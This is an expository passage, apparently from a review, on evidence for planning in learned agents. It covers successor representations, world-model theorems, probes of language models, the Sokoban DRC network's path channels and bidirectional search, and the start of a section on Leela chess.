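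Agents of this kind also show latent learning, because they can learn M without reward. In *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026) let a neural-network version explore a simulated 14-unit maze for 50 trials without reward. Once reward appeared, it learned the route faster than an agent that had not explored. Exploration helped the simulated agents most when each run ended where the reward would later be. Rats in an older experiment by Karn and Munn showed the same pattern. M records where the agent's own behaviour tends to lead, so exploration that ends at the future goal fills in the entries the agent later needs to reach it.

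So an agent can pass both classic tests by multiplying stored predictions by current rewards. It isn't a planner in the sense of Bush and colleagues, because it never forms sequences of future actions or compares them. Daw's task can't distinguish it from a planner either, since the odds linking symbols to screens stay fixed and only the rewards change.

### Changing the rewards or changing the route

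In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested whether people rely on such a representation. In their first experiment, 58 people watched sequences of three pictures that ended in different amounts of money, and learned which opening picture led to more. They then saw only the second and third pictures, after the experimenters had swapped either the final rewards or the links between those pictures, depending on the game. Either change made the other opening picture the better choice. People then rated the opening pictures again.

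A planner should adjust equally well to changed rewards and changed links, and an agent with chained values should adjust to neither, because it never sees the opening pictures again. People adjusted more to changed rewards than to changed links, but they did adjust somewhat to the links, and they took longer to answer when the links had changed. Momennejad and her co-workers concluded that people combine a successor representation with some real planning.

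A planner that learns about rewards faster than about links would produce the same asymmetry, so a second experiment put a new reward in a place people had learned to avoid. In the successor representation, M counts only visits made under the agent's usual policy, so its entry for that place is near zero and the new reward hardly affects the value of the starting point. A planner that is merely slow to learn links should have no trouble here. People did worse than after an ordinary change of reward, as the successor representation predicts.

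That second result has not held up so well. In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) ran a similar online task in which people looked for hidden cash in a virtual apartment. The main asymmetry was very strong in the comparison group of 130 low-risk drinkers. They adapted to changed rewards, but after a change in the links they switched paths no more often than in a control condition where switching was a mistake. Yet they found new rewards in rarely visited places about as readily as other new rewards. Musial and colleagues think people may have based their predictions on wandering at random through the apartment, not on their own preferred route. Models built on that assumption fitted somewhat better than a planner with separate learning rates, but the data didn't rule out the planner. The difference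 between changed rewards and changed links therefore looks solid, but its explanation looks much less certain.

People can also pass a devaluation test by working out the new values before they have to choose. In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018) scanned 24 people during a task in which later rewards changed and rest breaks came before the final choice. The more a person's brain activity during rest resembled activity from the earlier part of the task, the more likely that person was to switch to the better first choice. Such replay could update the stored value of the first choice during the break, so the person would only have to look it up when choosing.

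### A network that behaves like a planner

In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network on many episodes of the two-step task, using a standard reward-based algorithm and no world model. At each step the network received its last action, the last reward and its current observation. After training, the researchers froze the weights, so anything the network learned about the current odds of winning had to be in its activations. Like a planner, the network tended to switch its choice after a win on the unusual screen and to repeat it after a loss there. Prediction errors calculated from the network's value estimates also reflected the odds linking choices to screens, much like the signal in Daw's participants.

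Wang and colleagues described this as one learning process giving rise to another. The first adjusts weights slowly over many episodes and uses no model. The second runs quickly in the network's activations within an episode, and its choices look like those of an agent that has a model.

They may only look that way. In 2015 Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan had shown that sophisticated habits can produce the same pattern. In the version with pink and blue screens, four rules are enough:

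- after a win on pink, choose left;
- after a loss on pink, choose right;
- after a win on blue, choose right;
- after a loss on blue, choose left.

An agent that follows these rules switches after winning on the unusual screen and repeats after losing there, as in the planner's column. Each rule is an ordinary habit, except that its cue is a memory of the last trial. Reward can teach all four because the odds linking symbols to screens never change. Akam and his co-authors also described a more capable agent that uses several past trials to infer which screen is currently better and has a habit for each answer.

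The objection matters less for Daw's participants, who had only 201 trials to discover such rules, than for an animal or a network with many thousands. Wang's network had everything it needed to learn them, including memory and a record of its last action and reward. Its pattern of repeated choices is good evidence that it used the structure of the task, but can't show whether it predicted where each choice would lead.

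One remedy is to reverse the odds, so that left usually leads to blue. The four rules then give the wrong answer every time, while a planner that notices the reversal adapts. Akam later trained mice on a version with such reversals. A network would have to be tested on a reversal it had not met in training. Otherwise it could learn another four rules and a way to tell which set applies.

### Agents that forage

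The two-step task is so small that an agent can easily store a habit for every case. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in a much larger world called ForageWorld. An agent lives on a grid of 96 by 96 squares and sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. It has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators. Food comes from cows that gather in patches, and a patch runs out for a while when the agent eats there. Every episode has a new layout, so the agent can't memorise where the food is. The agents were networks with 512 recurrent units, which learned from reward over 3 billion steps without a world model. They were also trained to report their position relative to where they had started.

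In a new arena, the trained agents first made widening loops around the starting point, somewhat like ants and bees in unfamiliar surroundings. Later they went more directly between patches they had already found. Agents without recurrence got stuck in small loops and died much sooner, so memory mattered.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to 7,978 decisions to return to a patch, to predict which patch the agent chose. Agents preferred patches that they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows. They also avoided patches where they had met predators, but this effect was weaker. This is evidence that agents used several factors to choose between remembered places. It doesn't show that they planned, since an agent could attach a value to each remembered patch and head for the one with the highest value, much as Lind's simulated ravens did with objects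 on a tray.

Linear probes trained on the agent's activations predicted its past and future positions better than a baseline that used its average movement, up to 50 to 100 steps in either direction. In a later summary under the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) called this "a strong indicator of planning". They also acknowledged that planning is hard to recognise from behaviour alone, since an agent walking toward food might be following a route it has worked out, deciding from moment to moment, or using a simple rule.

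The probes don't establish which of these is happening. An agent near the edge of the arena will probably be closer to the middle 50 steps later, whether or not it has a plan. If the network encodes the agent's current position, a probe can combine that with the agent's usual movements to predict its future position better than chance. Consistent with this, when Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed the extra task of reporting the current position, the probes could no longer predict past or future positions better than the baseline. The agents also did worse in large arenas. Tracking their position evidently helped the agents navigate, but the result provides no separate evidence that the network planned a route in advance.

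The evidence is thin on all three conditions in Bush and colleagues' definition. A predicted position is not a sequence of actions. Nothing shows that the agents compared possible routes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also did not change the network's activations to see whether the agent would go somewhere else, or run a devaluation test. The agents may well plan, but a good memory for places and learned preferences would account for the study's findings. A sharper test would compare moments when an agent stands on the same square, facing the same way, but later goes to different patches. If a probe could predict which patch the agent would go to before it moved, the network would at least contain information about its destination. An intervention would be needed to find out whether that information affects where the agent goes.

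## What an agent must know about consequences

The agents in ForageWorld had the same needs all their lives, so a learned preference for each remembered place could have served them well. An agent that takes orders has a harder task because its goal can change. The robot at the locked box might have to fetch the key today, hang it back on the string tomorrow and open the box twice in a row the day after. It can't practise every order in advance, and a habit that earned reward under one order may be wrong under the next.

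The roboticist Rodney Brooks denied in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that a robot has to know what its actions lead to. As Richens, Abel and colleagues summarise his view in *General agents contain world models* (2025), the world is its own best model, and all intelligent behaviour can emerge in agents that keep sensing and reacting, without explicit representations of the world. They grant that the success of agents trained without a model has largely borne out this view, but they prove a theorem that limits it.

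### Reading a model off an agent's choices

The theorem concerns a world with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with some probability P, which never changes. The agent always sees which state it is in, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. (The locked box qualifies only if the robot can also hang the key back up and refill the box.)

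A goal is to reach a given state, or to take a given action there, either immediately, on the next step or eventually. Goals can be combined in a fixed sequence, and the depth n is the number of goals in that sequence. They can also be alternatives, so that achieving either is enough. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The failure rate δ is the largest fraction of the best possible success rate that the agent may lose. If a perfect agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The same δ applies to every goal up to depth n.

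Under these conditions, an observer who sees only which action the agent picks for each goal can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)))

Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people use "world model" for many things, from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use the term only for this set of estimates.

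Suppose that pulling the string drops the key half the time, so P = 0.5, and δ = 0.1. For goals of depth 11, the error is at most √(0.5/9), or about 0.24, so the observer could hardly tell a key that drops a quarter of the time from one that drops three-quarters of the time. For depth 101, the error is at most √(0.5/90), or about 0.075. Longer goals can also make up for poor performance. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as a perfect one, yet at depth 1,001 the error is still at most about 0.07. The bound is less useful for rare events. If the key drops once in a hundred pulls, the error at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 can reach 0.015, which is more than the probability itself, so the agent could treat the event as impossible.

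The proof turns each probability into a choice between two bets. Suppose the robot must pull the string ten times, hanging the key back up in between. It can bet that the key will drop at most k times by stepping left first, or that it will drop more than k times by stepping right first. The first step commits it to that bet, so a good agent steps towards the one it is more likely to win. If P = 0.7, the key drops at most 6 times with probability 0.35 and at most 7 times with probability 0.62. A perfect agent therefore steps right for every k up to 6 and left from 7 on. The observer raises k by one at a time, sees the switch at 7 and divides by 10 to get 0.7. An agent with δ = 0.1 must switch at the same point, because the worse bet never has as much as 90% of the better one's chance of winning. With δ = 0.5, the switch could come at 6, 7 or 8. Ten pulls make a goal of depth 21, and more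 pulls give a finer estimate.

These bets are awkward for a robot like Brooks's. It could learn how often the key drops by pulling the string and watching, but by then it would already have committed itself.

The argument does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate result. An agent that wants the key immediately pulls the string because no other action works better, and that choice is correct whether pulling works 1% or 99% of the time. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the size of any transition probability can be inferred from the behavior of even a perfect agent of this kind. They consider a world in which every action has the same effects, so all choices are equally good whatever the probabilities are. Brooks could therefore still be right about agents with very short horizons.

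Richens and colleagues also tried their method on agents that broke the theorem's conditions. They generated a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, and let agents wander in it at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps. Every agent then failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with these average errors:

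| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Going beyond depth 100 hardly helped, presumably because the remaining errors were in the agents' own estimates. Ten thousand random steps give about 100 tries of each action in each state, which leaves those estimates a few percentage points off. Richens and colleagues built each agent to learn an explicit model from these steps and to plan with it, though they hid the model from the extraction method. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method can recover an existing model, but it is no evidence that an agent trained only on reward will acquire one.

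### Chance and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two of the theorem's assumptions: that the agent never chooses at random and that it sees the true state.

An agent that chooses at random can hide what it knows. By tossing a coin over every bet, it wins at least half as often as a perfect agent while its choices reveal nothing. The extended theorem therefore requires δ below 0.5, and its guarantee is weaker. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and depth 101, the error is at most about 0.12, where the original bound gives 0.075. (Cifuentes also proved that simpler bets are enough for agents that don't randomise, such as whether the key is likelier to drop r times in a row or to stay up s times in a row.)

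The theorem also holds when the agent sees only part of the state, even if every state looks the same to it. The bets don't require the agent to carry out a plan, which it could hardly do without knowing where it is. They have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the string and pull it ten times. The agent needs skill only at the first step, where it has to know the odds.

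Cifuentes says this works because the goals refer to true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, even a perfect agent might not need to know the odds. The result might also fail if the agent were penalized for slowness. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) tests agents on predictions about their own observations and reaches a more modest conclusion. Different hidden worlds can produce the same observations, so good performance doesn't determine the hidden transition probabilities without further assumptions. But to perform well, an agent must remember enough to distinguish histories that call for different predictions. Nayebi's setting seems more realistic for agents that act on camera images or text.

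### Containing a model and using one

The result depends mostly on the assumption that a single failure rate, δ, holds for every goal up to depth n. Small weaknesses compound, so an agent that is 1% worse than perfect at one step succeeds only about a tenth as often as a perfect agent on a goal that repeats the step 230 times. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an imperfect agent chooses by the goal and the current state alone, its failure rate exceeds any given δ below 1 at some depth. Hardly any poor agent will therefore have a horizon long enough to guarantee that its model is excellent.

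However, the proof needs less than the theorem assumes, since Richens and colleagues use only a small set of the goals. Nayebi gets a similar result from average performance on such bets. Lu and colleagues test one transition at a time, which requires knowing or closely estimating its true probability. In a maze with 625 states, they put a key and a door where the agent had passed the test, and a pen and paper where it had not. The agent took nearly the best route to the key and the door, but often got stuck in loops when sent to write on the paper. An agent evidently needs to know consequences only at the steps its goals depend on.

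A harder objection is that information in a policy may never serve as a model. Imagine an agent that is nothing but an enormous table, listing the right action for every goal and every history. It would satisfy the theorem perfectly, and an observer could extract every transition probability from it. Yet the table never predicts that a key will drop. The observer makes that prediction, by comparing entries for many different bets. (*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes the method in just these terms, as querying the agent's mapping from goals to policies at different inputs.)

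Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning. The conference proceedings list their paper as *General agents need world models*, but the later title uses the more careful verb "contain". Their conclusion that there is "no model-free path to general agents" doesn't rule out model-free training. Researchers have found part of a transition model in the weights of a Sokoban network that learned only from reward.

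No real agent could be such a table, because the number of possible goals grows too fast with depth. A network that does well on long goals it has never encountered must be computing its answers somehow, and predicting consequences would be an efficient way to do it. That is a reasonable argument for planning, but it rests on efficiency, and the theorem adds little to it. Even the bets don't require searching through sequences of actions, because an agent that had stored the odds could compare two numbers, take the first step and then follow a fixed route to the string.

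### Knowing the better move and making a worse one

An agent can also have knowledge and not use it when choosing. Lu and colleagues make no claims about transitions that fail their test, because bad choices alone don't show whether an agent has a wrong model of its environment or plans badly with a correct one. To distinguish these cases, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, examined the internals of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, at 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, all of which are language models.

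In one task, a model had to cross a 5 by 5 grid with hidden obstacles. It saw only the four neighbouring squares, but the prompt kept a record of everything it had seen. The smaller Qwen model reached the goal on 13% of maps, and on 81% it went back and forth between the same moves. Luo and colleagues trained linear probes to read from the model's activations how far each move would leave it from the goal, given the obstacles it knew about. In the other task, WebShop, the model had to buy a product that fit a description from a simulated online shop. The researchers estimated the value of clicking on each product by letting the model continue from that point 40 times, and trained a probe to pick the better of two products.

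The table shows the share of decisions where the probe and the model differed on which option was better, and how the models performed before and after an intervention.

| Task and model | Probe right, choice wrong | Choice right, probe wrong | Effect of intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 58.3% | 1.8% | success 14% → 30% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS | 37.5% | 0.1% | success 58% → 64% |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | 34.2% | 0.2% | success 59% → 68% |
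| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 43.9% | 8.3% | reward 0.47 → 0.50 |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS | 39.8% | 12.7% | reward 0.42 → 0.46 |
| WebShop, Qwen 32B | 39.8% | 9.5% | reward 0.36 → 0.45 |

Luo and colleagues call this gap value-policy dissociation. A chess network can show something similar when it finds the solution to a puzzle and then discards it. The grid results are stronger than those from WebShop, where simply matching words in the product name to the description was already a strong guide. In the grid, the probe did well even where a known obstacle forced a detour and straight-line distance was misleading, so the network had probably taken the obstacle into account.

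It is less clear that the models had evaluated their moves and then ignored the result, because the probes may have done some of the evaluating. Luo and colleagues compared the probes with simple rules of thumb but did not report the raw-input check that Bush and colleagues used.

When Luo and colleagues pushed the activations along the probe's direction, the effects on the model's choice were weak and inconsistent. They then measured how activations differ between prompts with different values, such as two prompts that are identical except that a square is blocked in one and free in the other. Pushes based on those differences changed the choice more reliably, mainly in later layers, while random pushes of the same size did not. For the results in the last column, the researchers used a probe to identify the better option during each task and applied a push of this kind towards it. The gains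 confirm that the activations held information good enough to improve the model's decisions, but they don't show that the model uses this information without intervention.

A method that relies on choices would miss much of the knowledge these models encode, and Richens and colleagues acknowledge this risk for agents that plan badly. It is uncertain how far the finding extends, because the three models are small and well behind the best current ones, and Luo and colleagues read the activations before a model had written anything. They also did not prompt the models to reason, and they ran GPT-OSS at its lowest reasoning setting, so the gap may be smaller when a model first writes out reasoning about its options.

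## How a Sokoban network learned to search

The best evidence that a network can learn to plan from reward alone comes from the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In a Sokoban network, researchers have traced information about good moves from the weights that compute it to the moves that depend on it. The language models that Luo and colleagues studied held similar information but still often chose bad moves.

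A Sokoban player moves around a walled grid and must push four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. If that corner isn't a target, the level can no longer be won.

An agent needs to look ahead because a push that earns a reward can make a level unsolvable. Suppose one box is next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns a reward of 1 immediately but permanently blocks the player from entering the corridor. Finishing the level earns 10. With γ = 0.97, a bonus 40 moves away is still worth 10 × 0.97⁴⁰, or about 3, so the agent does better by first pushing the near box out of the way. But to learn this, it has to connect a push it makes now with a box it won't reach for many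 moves. Memorising levels doesn't help, because researchers train on hundreds of thousands of generated levels and test on new ones.

### A network that gains from extra time

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced the network that most of this research uses, known as DRC. Each of its three recurrent layers holds a grid of activations in the shape of the board, with 32 numbers for every square. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers on that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. Engineers call this operation a convolution. The network runs its stack of layers, f, three times on the same picture i before each move, so its new state s is

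sₜ = f(f(f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ), iₜ), iₜ)

Information mostly spreads one square per update, so a long route takes many updates to work out.

Nothing in this design requires the network to search. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of test levels. An agent built to imagine rollouts with a learned model solved 84%, and two networks structured to imitate standard planning procedures solved 56% and 57%.

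Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour and looked for three signs of it. A planner should cope with new combinations, and the network, which was trained with four boxes, did only 3.5% worse with seven. A planner should also need fewer examples. After training on 10,000 levels, the network did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on those it had trained on, while a smaller version did 33.5 points worse. A planner should also benefit from extra computation time. When the experimenters made the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start, the network solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while a recurrent network without the grid layout did not improve.

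The gain from thinking time is the most informative of the three, because the board doesn't change while the player stands still, so any improvement must come from further computation. But that computation might not be planning. The network resets at the start of every level and may just need a few updates to settle.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with a newly trained network. Extra time began to help within the first 70 million steps of training. The benefit then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, presumably because the network came to solve more of the medium ones without extra time. The network also waits unprompted, even though every idle move slightly reduces its reward. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) cites the earlier work's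 findings that the network often pauses for a few steps before acting and that its internal plan changes faster during those pauses. This suggests that it has learned to take more time when it needs it.

### An arrow on every square

Bush and colleagues looked for the plan itself, inside a DRC network that solved 97.3% of new levels. They guessed that a plan in Sokoban would consist of information about individual squares, and tested two kinds:

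- whether the player will step onto the square again and, if so, from which direction next time;
- whether the player will push a box off the square again and, if so, in which direction next time.

Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The correct answer depends on what the player does later, so the researchers could determine it only after the game. They trained linear probes to predict the answer from the network's activations at that square, and baseline probes to predict it from the raw board.

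The correct answer for most squares is "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by always giving that answer. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases, and averaged it over the five possible answers. A perfect probe scores 1.

| What the probe received | Player's next approach | Next box push |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer, one square | 0.85 | 0.87 |
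| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Last layer, 3 × 3 squares | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Raw board, 3 × 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |

A single square of the board reveals little about where a box will go, so the one-square baseline is easy to beat. But the network's activations still beat the baseline by a wide margin with nine squares. The extra eight squares add little information to the activations from the first, so most of the network's information about a square is in the activations at that square.

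The probes' outputs, drawn on the board, form a map of arrows that usually links each box to a target. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of timed actions, such as "left in three moves' time". Probes for those actions did only slightly better on the activations than on the raw board, even with 64 times as many weights. So the network seems to store its plan as a map, and where two paths cross, the map alone may not show which comes first.

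To watch plans form, the researchers made the player stand still for five steps in 1,000 games, which gave the network 15 extra updates. The probes' scores rose over those updates in every layer. (A rising score means that the arrows agree better with what the player went on to do. It would rise for a bad plan too, if the network stuck to it.)

On one board, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut the player off from another box, and then switched to a longer route. On another, they led two boxes to the same target until the route for one box changed. In other games, the experimenters added a wall across a planned route after play had begun, and the arrows switched to a detour. The training levels had no moving walls, so a stored response should fail to adjust to the new wall. When a wall disappeared and opened a shortcut, the arrows switched to it in three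 of the five examples shown. Because these boards were selected, they illustrate how the network evaluates plans but give little indication of how reliably it does so.

A test with corridors of different lengths gives firmer evidence. Each level had the trap described above, with a tempting target at the mouth and a second box at the far end. The network solved at least half the levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three idle steps to do the same when it was 14 squares long. The length shouldn't matter if the network only needed time to settle. The arrows showed the path growing backward from the far box to the mouth. The plan then changed to pushing the near box aside.

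### Writing a different plan into the network

Bush and colleagues next built 400 levels, each with a short route and a long one. The routes were for the player in 200 levels and for a box in the other 200. The network normally takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares along the short route, and to the start of the long route they added the vector for the direction that leads along it. An intervention counted as a success only if the player then solved the level using the long route. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar size.

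| Layer changed | Player redirected | Same, random vectors | Box redirected | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors redirected the player surprisingly often. Their results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points in the last layer, so some must have worked well by luck. The box result in that layer is clearer. In the examples shown, the rest of the arrows also changed to fit the longer route.

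These experiments show that the plan guides behaviour, but not that the network evaluates it. Another experiment comes closer to testing whether it does. On 200 corridor levels that the network never solved without extra time, the researchers marked the target square at the mouth as one the player would step onto, but gave no instruction about the near box. When the mark was in the second layer, the network often pushed that box aside and solved the level. Adding information about a later step had changed an earlier one, much as extra thinking time does.

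The plans and the benefit of thinking time also appeared together during training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million training steps for the first 50 million. The better the probes could read the arrows in a copy, the more extra levels that copy solved when given five idle steps. Many abilities improve early in training, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions.

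### How the network builds a route

Probes can locate a plan but can't be used to determine how the network forms it, so Taufeeque and colleagues examined the weights of the network from the 2024 study. It has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and each channel is a board-sized grid with one number per square. They inspected every channel by hand and found that 59 hold parts of planned paths. In a path channel for "right", a high number on a square means that a box or the player will move right from that square.

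Several mechanisms act on these path channels:

- **Starting.** Weights that respond to the picture of the board activate path channels next to boxes and targets.
- **Extending.** Other weights carry a path one square further. "Right" on one square activates "right" on the next, because that is where the push would take the box. A matching set of weights extends paths backward, from a target to the squares a box could come from. Weaker connections between directions let a path turn a corner.
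- **Stopping and pruning.** Walls produce negative numbers in the path channels. The extension weights carry these back along a path that has hit a wall, which erases its last few squares and allows another path to grow.
- **Competition.** On each square, the short-range channels for different directions suppress one another, so the strongest direction wins.

The extension weights encode how each push changes a box's position, so they contain part of a transition model. The network extends paths from both ends until they meet, which is bidirectional search. Bush and colleagues had already inferred this from watching the arrows. Bidirectional search can save a lot of work, because two short searches that meet usually examine fewer states than one long search.

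A small board shows how the parts work together. The player can stand on the open floor above row A and to the left of column 1. Walls run along the other two sides.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | box | floor | floor |
| B | floor | wall | wall |
| C | floor | floor | target |

In a simplified version of the process, "right" and "down" become active at A1, where the box is. "Right" also becomes active at C2, because pushing the box right from there would put it on the target. One update later, the paths from the box reach A2 and B1, and the path from the target extends back to C1.

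On the next update, the upper path reaches A3, which has walls to the right and below. The lower path extends down from B1 to C1, where it meets the path from the target and completes a plan: down, down, right, right. Negative numbers from the walls now spread back from A3 through A2 and weaken "right" at A1, so "down" wins the competition there and the player pushes the box down. Pushing the box to A3 would have lost the level, because the player couldn't get it out again. The real network makes nine layer updates before each move and extends paths from all four boxes and all four targets in parallel.

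Taufeeque and colleagues tested pruning by making the negative numbers near obstacles positive. On 512 levels, this stopped a neighbouring part of the path from fading in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves, but in only 48.9% of cases in the channels for the next ten or so moves. In the channels for nearer moves, negative numbers also arise from competition. When the researchers removed the connections through which "down" and "right" compete, two equally good paths both stayed active.

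Two boxes may need to cross the same square in different directions, one now and one much later. A map of arrows without separate channels for distant moves would have trouble representing both pushes. The network stores the later push in a long-range channel, then moves its arrow to a short-range channel once the earlier push is over.

To find out how much the network relies on stored paths, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels had carried over, so that those channels had to start again from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't due to the size of the groups.

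Understanding the mechanism also made it possible to fix a failure. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and on much larger ones the numbers representing a path fade as it gets longer, so its two halves don't meet. Multiplying the weights that update the layers' state by 1.2 kept the paths from fading out, and the network solved a 40 × 40 level. (The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its detailed results show that 1.2 worked and 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop.) A small probe had to choose the moves on boards this large because the network's output layer fits only the original size.

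Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels and extension weights, and most showed the same pattern of competition. In the original network, competition emerged between 10 and 19 million steps into a two-billion-step training run, less than 1% of the way through.

### Whether it counts as search

The network overlays all its candidate paths on a single map, whereas a textbook search program keeps them separate and scores each one. Taufeeque and colleagues list four things a search algorithm needs, and the network has a rough counterpart to each. Its path channels represent states, its extension weights act as a transition model, its bias toward straight lines determines what to explore next, and the strength of its activations provides a value for choosing between the results.

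The value is the oddest of the four. The path channels don't keep track of length, even though every move reduces the reward. In one test, the network started with two partly built paths, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer path. When the longer path had three squares to go and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. Normally all paths start growing at the same time, so short ones tend to reach the target first and get chosen. Breadth-first search, a standard method for finding routes, also favors short paths because it completes them first, without comparing total lengths. The missing score is therefore a poor reason to deny that the network searches, since it still extends several candidate sequences, drops those that fail and acts on what is left.

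A more serious gap is that extension and pruning, which explain well how a box gets around a wall, explain less well how the network decides which box to move first. Taufeeque and colleagues say they don't yet know when it switches between boxes. They also found that a trivial change, such as moving the player one square, sometimes changes which plan the network chooses. Yet much of Sokoban's difficulty comes from boxes getting in each other's way. The evidence that the network accounts for such conflicts in advance comes mostly from the corridor levels and the interventions on them, and nobody has worked out the full mechanism.

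Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser, a term from 2019 for an AI that has learned to pursue a goal through its own internal reasoning. The label is reasonable if joining boxes to targets counts as the goal, but that goal is very narrow, and the weights that start each path tie the search to it.

### Concepts chosen in advance

Bush and colleagues chose their two concepts in advance, and a probe can find only what it is trained to find. Their method could still have failed, as it did for the list of future actions. The later work also found the path channels without probes, although people still had to label the channels and could not interpret 21 of them. Changing the channels directly altered the player's next move more reliably than using the probes' vectors, at 53.2% against 20.7% for the player's own path and 86.3% against 82.5% for box paths. The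 probes' vectors evidently included some channels that merely correlate with the plan.

AI research agents have since partly checked these findings. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a trained network and the game to six agents. The agents ran on models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and worked in a shared research environment called Station. They had to find out whether the network forms internal plans, without being told what Bush and colleagues had found. (Chung was also an author of that earlier study.) On average over three runs, they recovered 8.33 of the earlier study's 11 main findings. They did best on probing, and generally settled on concepts similar to the original ones. They did worse at explaining how plans form and at changing them, and they missed the bidirectional search altogether.

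The agents had no web access, but their models may have been trained on the 2025 paper. Memory alone can hardly explain the result, because other research systems using models from the same set recovered only 6.1% to 19.2%. Those systems often chose unsuitable things to probe for early on and never corrected the mistake. The Station result is therefore modest evidence that the arrows are a natural description of the network, but it is no evidence for the account of how the network builds them.

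### One game and one kind of network

Sokoban suits this method of planning unusually well because boxes and targets are obvious starting points for the two ends of a plan. The network also suits Sokoban, since its layers have the shape of the board and its local weights match a game in which each push affects only neighbouring squares. Its designers used only standard parts and no explicit world model, but those parts happened to give the network a grid on which it could represent a plan. When Guez and colleagues replaced the grid-shaped layers with recurrent layers that had no grid, the success rate fell from 99% to 74%.

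Bush and colleagues found the same two concepts in two other networks, so repeating the three layers isn't essential. One network has nine layers and runs once per move, while the other has a single layer that runs nine times per move. Interventions could redirect both. The nine-layer network solved 94.2% of new levels, and five idle steps let it solve another 5.3% of medium levels. The single-layer network solved 84.9% of new levels, and the idle steps let it solve only another 0.8% of medium levels.

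A network of 24 blocks with no recurrence also showed signs of planning. Probes for box pushes improved until about the tenth block, and probes for the player's path until about the sixteenth, as if the network worked out where the boxes should go and then how the player should move. On two of the four boards shown, it had a complete plan by the tenth block. These results make it less likely that planning depends on carrying a state from one move to the next. However, the network still processes the board as a grid.

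There is less evidence of learned planning in other games. Guez and colleagues got strong results with DRC in several, including a maze task, a puzzle with coloured keys and some Atari games, but they measured only performance. Bush and colleagues report preliminary signs of internal planning in Mini PacMan, where the player eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. The ghosts make the game less predictable than Sokoban, but it is also played on a grid with local rules. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

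## Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess is a harder test of planning than Sokoban because an opponent answers every move and some pieces can act across the whole board. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is the strongest chess program built on a neural network. It normally pairs its network with a separate search program, but researchers can run the network alone, so that it chooses each move in a single pass through its layers. A bot that plays this way, with a slightly smaller network than the one most of this research uses, has passed a rating of 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It is stronger than most amateurs but weaker than the best human players.

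Leela's network was trained on the output of a search algorithm, so it may have learned to reproduce the results of search without learning the procedure. The Sokoban network learned to search without such training.

### Training on the results of search

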